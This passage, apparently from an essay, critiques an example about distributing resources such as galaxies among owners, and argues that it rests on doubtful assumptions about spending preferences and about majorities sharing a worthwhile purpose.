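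The example also assumes a great deal about what people want. If owners always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared purposes, as many people roughly do today, they will not spend more when those purposes become cheaper. Forethought mentions that under some preferences, wider distribution would even reduce that spending. The owners must also share a worthwhile purpose. A majority might vote for something empty or cruel, and an owner who did not share its values would have to use her galaxy for that purpose until the majority changed its mind.
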